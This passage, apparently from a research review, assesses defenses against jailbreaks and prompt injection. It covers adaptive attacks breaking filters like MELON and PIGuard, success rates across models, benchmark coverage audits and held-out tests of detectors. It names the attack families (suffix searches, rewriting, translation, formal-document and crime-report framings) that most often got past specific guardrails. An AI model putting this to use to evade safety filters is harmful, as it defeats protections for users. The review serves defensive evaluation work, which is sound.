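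The competition also had matching challenges with and without each defense, and the share of submissions that succeeded shows differences between defenses that the totals don't. With Spotlighting, the share rose on four of six models, including from 29 to 44 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With PromptGuard, it rose on five of six. The defenses probably didn't make the agents weaker, since different people may have entered the two challenges or learned from one before trying the other. MELON was the clear exception, lowering the share on five of six models, including from 11.1 to 0.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. Competitors still produced 69 successful injections against MELON, so it counts as broken, even though most of their attempts failed.

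### Why success on a fixed set is weak evidence

In computer security, researchers judge a defense by how it holds up against the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and can choose any input. Average performance on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to what such an attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues add that designers often build a defense from example attacks and rely on it to generalize. In most of machine learning, a system that generalizes imperfectly is still useful because its inputs are not chosen to defeat it, but an attacker looks for the inputs that a defense gets wrong.

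A good score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defense is robust if most weak defenses also score well. Suppose that 10 percent of new defenses are robust and always pass the test, and that 90 percent of weak defenses also pass. Passing then raises the probability that a defense is robust from 10 percent to only 11 percent. If only 10 percent of weak defenses passed, it would raise the probability to 53 percent. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and the twelve defenses can't provide an estimate because Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover different techniques. But most of the twelve had reported near-zero attack success rates and then failed against adaptive attacks, which is what we would expect if weak defenses usually pass fixed tests.

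Passing an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defense is safe either. Nasr and colleagues write that any such experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Objections

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation and tested only whether each defense could be beaten, not how much computation that required. A defense that made attacks take a thousand times more computation would be worth having even if it failed this test. Most of the defenses tested on AgentDojo, though, could be beaten with few queries. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

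The feedback the search attacker received is harder to defend as realistic. The attacker saw the agent's output after every try, and sometimes a detector's confidence score. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never learn how a stranger's agent responded. They could practice on their own copy of the same product, unless the vendor noticed and stopped them, but they probably wouldn't see the detector's score.

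Small attack budgets can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Discussing a case where 6,000 injection attempts failed, Willison (2026) accepts that developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent anywhere an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

Another objection is that nobody should rely on a single defense, and the main experiments tested each one alone. If two independent layers each let through 20 percent of attacks, together they would let through 4 percent, but an attacker can optimize against both at once, so their failures need not be independent. Some of the AgentDojo results do combine two layers, because Nasr and colleagues ran the filters and MELON on Meta SecAlign as well as on Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from. With PIGuard, switching from Llama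 3.3 to Meta SecAlign changed the search's success rate from 61 to 64 percent, but the median number of queries rose from 45 to 93. With MELON, the same switch lowered the success rate from 95 to 84 percent and raised the median from 13 queries to 77. The second layer slowed attacks more than it stopped them, which could still help a company that monitors its systems and can block an account after a few dozen suspicious attempts.

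A defense against common attacks still has value, because most attackers are not experts. Nasr and colleagues agree, and call detectors a useful but limited component of a broader defense. But a particular detector may not be worth using. On Gemini, PromptGuard stopped few of even the default injections, and the two filters that stopped the most also left the agent unable to complete many ordinary tasks. A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can send the same injection to thousands of users, since 10,000 emails with a 1 percent success rate would hijack about 100 agents.

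Adaptive results are hard to reproduce and compare, which is the objection most relevant to benchmarks. The outcome depends on the attacker's skill and budget, and the search attack's results varied a lot from run to run. Outsiders can't repeat the reinforcement learning attack exactly, because its attacking model is closed. These problems matter little for refuting a claim of robustness, since anyone can check a successful attack once its text is public. But researchers need the same test every time to rank two defenses or track progress.

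A benchmark can use the same attacking program each time instead of the same attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, does this for 21 scenarios, using a language model that reads the defender's replies and changes its approach between rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The success rate was 0 to 1 percent when only the attacker's first message was counted, so a static test made from those messages would have shown nearly perfect security.

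This solution creates a new target, however, and Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to design defenses around their attacks, because resisting them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where many defenses stopped the PGD attack but were not robust. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their own defenses by hand and release them in a form that is easy for others to attack. They also urge companies to keep paying human red-teamers and to tell them exactly which defenses are in place. They did not give red-teamers this information in their own competition.

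### What developers tested in 2026

Developers of leading models publish a system card with each release, describing how they tested the model. Some cards now include tests with attackers who adapt, and some report how attack success grows with repeated attempts. Figures for two Claude models show why the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the November 2025 model's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

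| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | – | – | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | – | – | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 0% | – | – | 0% |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38 percent of the time with ten attempts and 99 percent of the time with a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is close to the real figure, but the one for a hundred is far too high. The model evidently resists almost every attack in some scenarios and fails after a few tries in others. Limiting an attacker to ten attempts would therefore help a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks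 best of the models compared, while attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92 percent of the time.

Later in 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 percent of the time with reasoning turned on, or 2.09 percent with added safeguards. VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser agent is 31 percent before safeguards. Publishing only the coding result would make the model look much safer.

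By July, the browser results were much better. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 with Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode the rate was 3.7 percent, so the zero is a result for the whole product rather than the model alone. The smaller Sonnet 5 did better without Auto Mode, at 0.93 percent. The zero is the best evidence so far for combining layers of defense, but it comes from tests with one attacker, and Nasr and colleagues had just overturned results of that kind for PIGuard and MELON.

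Anthropic also compares models on an external Gray Swan benchmark, and in June it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, describes the new model as the company's most robust to date on that benchmark. The card also lists separate injection tests for coding, computer use and browsing. Resistance to other attacks did not improve similarly. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than other recent Claude models to mishandle a harmful request sent in a single message, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic has since replaced both models with those announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

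OpenAI has added prompt-injection results to its card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks sent directly through chat seldom worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A test limited to direct messages would have missed the more serious weakness.

Gray Swan designed a public competition with the British and American AI institutes and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Competitors had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is harder than the hijacking that AgentDojo scores and closer to what a real attacker would want. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model.

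Adaptive jailbreaks still work better than fixed ones on recent models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks from four families on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and a majority vote of three judge models. Fixed ways of disguising a request, called static obfuscation, almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search, which works like TAP, broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5 percent of the requests. Some of the gap comes from retries, because the adaptive attack had more chances at each request. Even so, Opus 4.8 would get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark of fixed disguises.

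## 2026: audits of what benchmarks cover and which ones get used

Opus 4.8 resisted almost every fixed disguise, but adaptive attacks still worked on it, so its score depended heavily on which attacks the testers chose. In 2026 several teams examined that choice across many benchmarks, and they first had to decide what to count.

### A grid of targets and techniques

The largest audit is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Karthik Raghu Iyer and three colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They collected 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026 and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract the named attacks on deployed models. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks. They then sorted the attacks into 507 types. (For 106 of these types the papers contained no example, and the team added them because such attacks seemed possible.)

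Each attack type has a place in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's possible targets, and the six columns are techniques, defined by the layer of defense they get around. The numbers below are how many attack types each cell contains. Letters mark the cells that HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
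|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together fill six of the 24 cells, or 25 percent. Without the two cells where HarmBench has only a few methods, the figure is 17 percent. Iyer and colleagues also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues describe all three as having no cells in common.

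None of the six benchmarks tests anything in the bottom row or the last column. The bottom row contains attacks that make a model slow, expensive or unreliable. One attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another cut a service's capacity to 1 percent with five requests a minute. A judge that reads only the answer would miss both, so a benchmark for such attacks would also have to record cost and response time.

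Attacks on model internals interfere with the model's computation. One suppresses the tokens a model uses to refuse and succeeded on 96 percent of AdvBench's requests, compared with 69 percent for GCG. Some of these attacks require the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer designing a prompt filter therefore isn't necessarily wrong to ignore this column. The empty bottom row is harder to justify, because an ordinary user can send a prompt that wastes computation.

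### Why the same audit gives 25 percent and 80 percent

Iyer and colleagues report a second figure for the same six cells, about 80 percent. It comes from counting attack types instead of cells:

coverage by cell = 6 / 24 = 25%

coverage by type = (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) / 507 = 81%

The first measure gives every cell the same weight, although one cell contains 125 types and another contains one. The second weights each cell by the number of types people have described. Benchmarks do well on the second measure because they test the area researchers have studied most, and three-quarters of the types are in the top row.

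Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. They argue that service disruption has few types because few people have studied it, which doesn't make it less dangerous. This is a fair objection to the 80 percent figure, but the 25 percent figure depends on how they drew the grid. Coverage would be 75 percent if the grid listed only targets (three of four) and 83 percent if it listed only techniques (five of six). Iyer and colleagues correctly reply that merging techniques can't fill the service disruption row, so the list of gaps is more reliable than any percentage.

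Both measures also give credit for a whole cell even if the benchmark tests only a small part of it. HarmBench, for example, gets full credit for obfuscation without testing any ciphers. Its 18 methods can match at most 18 of the 507 types, or less than 4 percent. Measured coverage can therefore be 4, 25 or 80 percent, depending on the size of the categories and how much of a category a benchmark must test.

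*MechAudit-40* (2026), a study of detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, raises a different problem with such totals. A success rate has no clear meaning if it mixes different kinds of failure, such as getting past a refusal and triggering an unauthorized tool call. HarmBench isn't expected to test for stolen emails, so it may be fairer to judge each benchmark within its own row, where HarmBench covers four of six techniques. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover only one technique for taking control of tools, but it accounts for 45 of the row's 68 types.

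### Names, errors and interests

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. Someone who counted names would overestimate how many different attacks researchers had tried. The figures also show that GCG remains well known, although a paper can mention an attack without running it.

Matching names against the list of types settled only about 5 percent of the classifications, and Gemini made the rest. Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's decisions, and the team reports that 92 percent were correct. That figure depends on how strict the reviewer is, because one accepted 92 percent of the decisions they compared and the other, who wanted the most specific type available, accepted 72 percent. On 115 attacks that both classified independently, they chose the same type 70 percent of the time and the same cell 86 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified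 the 200 attacks and agreed with Gemini on the target 94.5 percent of the time, but on the cell only 80.5 percent. The two models disagreed most often over whether an attack counted as persuasion or obfuscation. The grid's rows, which show the target, are therefore more dependable than its columns.

Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks in 13 papers that an expert read closely, though it reported none that weren't there. All nine were little known, so the audit probably undercounts lesser-known attacks.

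These errors do not affect the 25 percent figure, because the team read each benchmark's documentation and placed it in the grid by hand. Oddly, though, the grid lists no attack types that steal information through indirect injection, although InjecAgent has 32 attacker instructions for doing that. The team probably filed such attacks under control of tools.

Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe that public tests leave them exposed. The papers came from a database run by Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its criteria for including them. Iyer and colleagues compared the database with an independent survey's references and found that it contained only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, though their list of attack types already included the techniques from the other 18. Readers can easily check the main gaps for themselves, since HarmBench's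 published scoring doesn't measure response time or cost.

### A second map, for prompt injection only

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, ignoring what the text asks for and how it reaches the model. The six classes cover changes to the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for obeying it, the situation or role described, and the form of answer demanded. The paper merges 20 public datasets into 444,498 attack instructions and classifies several thousand of them.

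Iyer and colleagues' grid gives InjecAgent and AgentDojo full credit for indirect injection because that column describes how the injected text arrives. Damianakis and Psounis looked instead at how injections are constructed, and found that widely used agent benchmarks test only part of the range. The defense PIGuard stopped every default injection in AgentDojo but missed a billing notice with changed payment details, though both attacks would belong in the grid's indirect injection column.

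Damianakis and Psounis also examined LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. Competitors favored ways of constructing attacks that appear less often in benchmarks, which is evidence that attackers and benchmark designers make different choices. Only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions in LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal, so the finding doesn't show that the methods benchmarks neglect work better.

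### Which benchmarks researchers take up

A benchmark influences only the people who use it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for what popular benchmarks have in common. They compared 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024 with 382 other papers on the same topics. Of the benchmarks, 12 covered jailbreaks, 6 covered prompt injection and 13 covered hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

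Two researchers spent up to four hours trying to run each benchmark's code. They found that 39 percent ran without changes, and another 29 percent ran after they fixed problems such as mismatched software versions or broken file paths. The code that worked took about two hours to set up and run. Two teams reporting results on the same benchmark may therefore have repaired it differently and run slightly different tests.

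No central record shows who uses which benchmark, so Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citations per day. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of each benchmark's most prominent author, where 1 would mean identical orderings. (An h-index of 40 means 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those with no accessible code, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no clear advantage over those with no accessible code. Scores for how well the code was written and maintained did not correlate significantly with adoption.

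These results fit the idea that convenience matters, since a researcher with a deadline will cite, and probably use, a benchmark whose code runs. But Chu and colleagues warn that they can't identify causes from the correlations they found. Prominent researchers may attract attention through their reputation, or they may build better benchmarks. They may also have more time and money to make code work, which would make it hard to separate prominence from working code in a sample of 31.

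Many papers cite a benchmark as background without running it, so citation counts don't reliably measure use. Chu and colleagues also did not examine which attacks the popular benchmarks contain or what defenders built after using them, so their study cannot establish whether a benchmark's attacks change anyone's choice of defense. They do show that benchmarks probably spread for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code. When they ranked the benchmarks and the other papers together, the benchmarks did not place significantly higher for citations. The benchmarks did place higher for GitHub stars, although the other papers usually had the higher averages.

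### Thirty attacks on ten models

Testing models with a long list of attacks reveals weaknesses that a narrow list misses. Fang and colleagues tested ten models on AdvBench's requests using the 30 attacks that their automated system had reproduced, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked the safest by a wide margin. The attacks succeeded 9.13 percent of the time on average, and half of them never succeeded. Yet Mousetrap, which scrambles the request and has the model reconstruct it in steps, succeeded 82 percent of the time. Another attack, which presents the request as part of a crime report, succeeded 51 percent of the time. These two attacks account for nearly half of the model's average. Without them, the average would be about 5 percent, and a reader would have little reason to suspect a serious weakness.

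Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0 to 94 percent. TAP, one of HarmBench's attacks, never succeeded, and neither did DeepInception, a 2023 attack that places stories inside stories. GPT-5.1 would have an attack success rate of 0 percent on a suite containing only those two, and 86 percent on a suite containing only JAILCON-CIT and AIR, which succeeded 94 and 78 percent of the time.

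The two models are also vulnerable to different disguises. Attacks that present a request as code, a database query or another formal document succeeded 65 percent of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with 26 percent for obfuscation. On GPT-OSS-120B, formal-document attacks succeeded only 2 percent of the time. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants may be more open to such attacks because they have to handle code and specifications reliably. None of HarmBench's automated methods specializes in formal documents, so the benchmark would do little to reveal the type of attack that works best on GPT-5.1.

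Small differences in these results mean little, because the reproduced attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and some attacks had more tries than others. Neither problem could easily explain a gap between 0 and 94 percent. Fang and colleagues' list also leaves out attacks that need gradients or use images, because their software doesn't support them. It therefore doesn't include GCG, the attack mentioned most often in Iyer and colleagues' collection.

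### What four recent defense papers tested

The four recent defense papers below are examples to compare with the benchmarks. They describe their attacks clearly, but they are neither a survey nor a random sample, and four others might give different results.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that compares prompts and answers with a growing library of known jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests combinations of 15 existing defenses. *THRD* (2026) presents a defense for long conversations, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tests its defense on ten jailbreaks.

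| Work | Attacks tested | Families that HarmBench and JailbreakBench lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, mutated templates, role-play, Base64, combined attacks | Encodings |
| Luo and Han | 19 attacks, including GCG, TAP, persuasion, role-play, code, reversed text and translation | Encodings, code |
| *THRD* | X-Teaming, Tempest, AutoDAN | Conversations |
| *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | Ten attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a template with random search | None among these four |

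All four papers include attacks from the standard suites. GCG and AutoDAN, both released three years earlier, each appear in three of the papers. The first claim about benchmarks predicts this overlap, but any researcher might include these attacks for comparison because they are well known.

Three of the four also tested something that HarmBench and JailbreakBench lack. Two tested encodings, and *THRD* presents a defense made for conversations. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another defense paper, names ciphers, translation and conversations among the reasons for wanting a defense that works against many kinds of attack. Defenders in 2026 evidently look beyond the attacks in the two best-known jailbreak suites, but they still use other parts of those suites. *THRD* takes its harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, while Luo and Han use JailbreakBench's requests with HarmBench's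 judge. In this small sample, the standard requests have stayed in use more than the standard attacks have.

A filter tested on a family of attacks can still miss many of them. Chang and colleagues' filter caught every role-play template and 98 percent of the Base64 prompts, but only 70 to 77 percent of PAIR's prompts, depending on the target model. They explain that templates closely resemble one another, whereas PAIR rewrites each prompt and produces much more varied text. Among existing guardrails, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's PromptGuard caught none of the Base64 prompts, while Llama Guard 4 caught all of them.

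Luo and Han leave out conversations and agents because they consider a single direct prompt the basic form of jailbreak, and expect techniques that work with one prompt to work in less restricted settings too. That is true of attacks, but a defense against single prompts won't necessarily work in a conversation. *THRD* presents its method as necessary because earlier defenses don't track risk from one turn to the next.

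### Ease of automation or ease of use

The rival explanation is that benchmark designers and defenders both concentrate on attacks that are easy to automate. A review by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, offers some support. They sort 34 jailbreaks by mechanism, and 23 fall into three groups: attacks guided by gradients or probabilities, attacks written by another language model, and attacks that follow a human-designed strategy. They attribute the success of these groups to effectiveness, generality and ease of execution. The first two groups, which contain 15 of the attacks, generate prompts automatically.

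HarmBench's lack of ciphers was already hard to explain by how easy attacks are to run, and the review has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues list only three attacks that use ciphers, translation or similar disguises, although according to their table none of the three needs feedback from the target, a helper model or any training. Such attacks may be rare in the literature because a simple trick leaves little to publish, while researchers can always make a search procedure faster. If so, ease is not the only factor that determines which attacks get published.

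Research on prompt injection gives a better test, because the attacks that are easy to automate differ from those that are easy to run. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defenses. In 14 of the attack papers, a program searches for the best injection, but defenders and benchmark designers still tested mainly hand-written templates. If they chose attacks only for ease of automation, they should have used those searches more often.

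In work on both jailbreaks and prompt injection, defenders tested the attacks that came with the benchmark. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench together with the code for GCG, and defenders tested the suffixes it generates. When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo with a few ready-made injection templates, defenders tested those. This pattern fits the idea that benchmarks shape testing by making some attacks convenient to use better than it fits the rival explanation. However, defenders might have avoided compute-heavy searches even if AgentDojo had included them, because some injection searches need gradients and running an agent through a whole task takes more compute than getting one reply from a chatbot.

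The most direct link between a dataset's popularity and a defense is in Chang and colleagues' filter, which periodically looks for new jailbreak datasets, chooses among them partly by popularity, and adds their prompts to its library. A widely used dataset therefore helps determine what the filter can recognize, without any person choosing it. The filter also collects strategies from new research papers, which could make it less dependent on popular datasets. It is harder to interpret the choice of attacks used to test the filter, because most came from JailbreakRadar, a benchmark that three of the five researchers had helped to build. When the same people make a benchmark and a defense, their view of which attacks matter can shape both.

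Defenses can also shape the list of attacks. Luo and Han first tested three famous persona templates, which succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7 and 5 percent for plain requests. Developers had probably trained these models to refuse the templates, so Luo and Han dropped the whole family from later rounds. They then ran their main tests of defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where one of the dropped templates had succeeded 99 and 64 percent of the time. Role-play is missing from the final list because of earlier defenses, but a reader who saw only that list might think the defenders had overlooked it.

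It is also unclear how much any shared benchmark determines how defenses are tested. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defenses and found no common evaluation procedure, so they had to follow each paper's own. If every team chooses its own setup, a single list of attacks can't explain all their choices, though several convenient lists still could.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks may also favor certain defenses through the users' tasks, not only through the attacks. In most agent benchmarks, the user's request fully specifies what to do. Making the agent ignore outside text barely reduces performance on such tasks, but this defense fails when the agent has to follow a configuration file or choose its next step from what it reads. They built a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on such information and tested eight defenses on it. None was secure, useful and fast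 at once. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn's less predictable tasks fits their argument. But the basic idea behind CaMeL is older than AgentDojo, so AgentDojo could have favored that design without inspiring it.

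## Tests on attack families a defense has not seen

Overlap between benchmarks and defenses would matter little if defenses also stopped attacks that their designers had never tried. Checking this requires a held-out family of attacks that the designers use only for testing. Published results range from almost no detection to almost complete detection, partly because researchers draw the boundaries between families differently.

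### How a leave-one-family-out test works

A single held-out family could be unusually easy or hard, so a leave-one-family-out test gives each family a turn:

1. Sort the attacks into K families.
2. Remove one family from the training data and from the data for choosing the defense's settings.
3. Train the defense on the remaining families and on harmless prompts.
4. Measure how much of the removed family the defense catches, and how many new harmless prompts it wrongly flags.
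5. Put the family back, remove the next one and train again from scratch.

The usual summary is the mean over all K rounds:

mean held-out recall = (1/K) × Σₖ R(D₋ₖ, Fₖ)

Here D₋ₖ is the defense trained without family k, and R is its recall, the share of attacks in Fₖ that it catches.

The result depends heavily on how step 1 groups attacks into families. Suppose a collection contains four mechanisms, and a detector recognizes a mechanism only after training on examples of it. If each mechanism is one family, the detector's mean recall is 0. If a researcher instead splits each mechanism into two families, perhaps because two papers gave it different names, every removed family leaves a near-copy in the training data. Mean recall rises to 100 percent, although the detector has not improved. HarmBench lists three versions of GCG as separate methods, and R2D2, which trained on GCG, stopped nearly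 all attacks from these versions, while attacks that rewrite the request still got through.

Broad categories cause the opposite problem, because they can combine attacks that a defense handles very differently. Wang and colleagues sorted nine attacks into five categories in their comparison of guardrails. The table shows how often each attack got past three guardrails that read only the prompt, in tests with Llama 3 8B.

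| Attack | Category | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates posted online | Manual | 0% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| GCG | Optimization | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Optimization | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Generation | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| TAP | Generation | 94% | 6% | 7% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | Implicit | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Translation into Bengali | Implicit | 100% | 79.7% | 34.9% |
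| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 99.5% | 75.7% | 74% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 100% | 98% | 96% |

LLM-Fuzzer and TAP are in the same category because both use a language model to write prompts. Prompt Guard stopped every LLM-Fuzzer prompt but only 6 percent of TAP's. LLM-Fuzzer mutates human-written templates, and Prompt Guard also stopped every template posted online, so it probably recognizes features that the mutated prompts share with those templates. The category average of 47 percent would not describe either attack.

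All three guardrails let most of the multi-turn attacks through. X-Teaming adapts to the defense, so its results reflect the attacker's effort as well as the attack family. ActorAttack used the same prompts against every guardrail and got past each one at least 74 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues used the guardrails as released and did not control their training data, so this isn't a strict held-out test. Attacks that got past a guardrail could still fail, because Llama 3 often refused the request on its own. Without any guardrail, the Bengali prompts succeeded 4.4 percent of the time and ActorAttack 22.7 percent.

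A defense may even make a model more vulnerable to attacks outside the family it was built for. In these tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 13 to 2 percent, but ActorAttack's rose from 23 to 89 percent. That rise is so large that it may be partly due to a quirk in how SmoothLLM handled conversations.

### One guard, two kinds of search

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests two kinds of search against the same seven defenses on Vicuna, using JailbreakBench's 100 requests. One is a genetic search similar to AutoDAN, which picks and rearranges sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and puts them in front of the unchanged request. The other uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, much as PAIR does. Both searches took the defense into account. The table gives attack success rates over three runs.

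| Defense | Genetic search | Rewriting search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model that checks prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Voting over altered copies, as in SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% |

The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the rewriting search tried 24. This smaller budget probably explains much of why rewriting did worse against the undefended model. With the refusal prompt, attack success fell from 75 percent under the genetic search to 7 percent under rewriting, but the difference in budgets means this doesn't show that the prompt works ten times better against rewriting. A fairer comparison is between each defense and the undefended model under the same search. The refusal prompt did nothing against the genetic search but prevented about two-thirds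 of the rewriting search's successes. A longer rewriting search might have removed that difference.

The guard prevented about 96 percent of the genetic search's successes but only about 13 percent of the rewriting search's. (These shares are approximate because each genetic search against a defense began with prompts from the undefended run.) Budget can't explain the difference, because the rewriting search tried a thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search and still beat the guard far more often. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because rewriting beat the guard in 17 to 22 percent of attempts in each of the three runs.

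Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to what each search changes. The genetic search only surrounds the request with other sentences, so the guard can still recognize it, whereas the rewriting search changes the request itself into one that the guard classifies as harmless. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would keep the guard and discard the refusal prompt, and one who tested only with the rewriting search might do the reverse. However, the refusal prompt also raised the share of JailbreakBench's harmless requests that Vicuna refused from 8 percent to 39 percent.

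### Detectors that read activations

Some detectors read a model's internal activity instead of the prompt, partly because a rewritten request might still be detectable as harmful there. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on four models with attacks from twelve families. Although they did not run a leave-one-family-out test, all twelve families were new to two of the detectors, which had learned to recognize harm from ordinary harmful requests.

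One of these two is Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful example prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts the examples by how close they are to a new prompt, and finds the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σⱼ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful examples that are closer than the jth nearest harmless one. If no harmful examples are nearby, r has its lowest possible value, (k + 1)/2. MTK flags a prompt when its values of r across the layers look unusual for a harmless prompt.

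Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that MTK would flag about 5 percent of real users' harmless prompts. The table shows the share of each attack family that MTK caught at that threshold.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
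| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues class both SAA and GCG as suffix attacks, but on Llama 3, MTK caught nearly all the GCG prompts and almost none of the SAA prompts. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had even fewer harmful examples near them than harmless prompts did. MTK's perfect detection of SAA on Mistral was partly luck, since the rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent when the researchers changed only the random choice of example prompts.

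Some of these failures depend on a small difference in the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11 percent of SAA prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of harmless ones, but it caught all the SAA prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 7.6 percent. This problem doesn't show up in AUROC, a common summary score that gives the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. For SAA on Llama 2, AUROC was 0.94, which looks excellent.

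A detector can also appear to transfer well because it flags too much. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using a tidy collection of written instructions, MTK caught an average of 96.5 percent of attacks on Llama 2. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 24 percent of real users' harmless prompts. When false alarms on real users' prompts were limited to 1 percent, none of the four detectors caught more than an average of 42 percent of attacks on any model.

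To help MTK catch the family it had missed, the researchers then replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts in the style of SAA and reset the threshold. The results below include a control in which they replaced the same examples with other ordinary harmful requests.

| Model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA examples | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, SAA examples |
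|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
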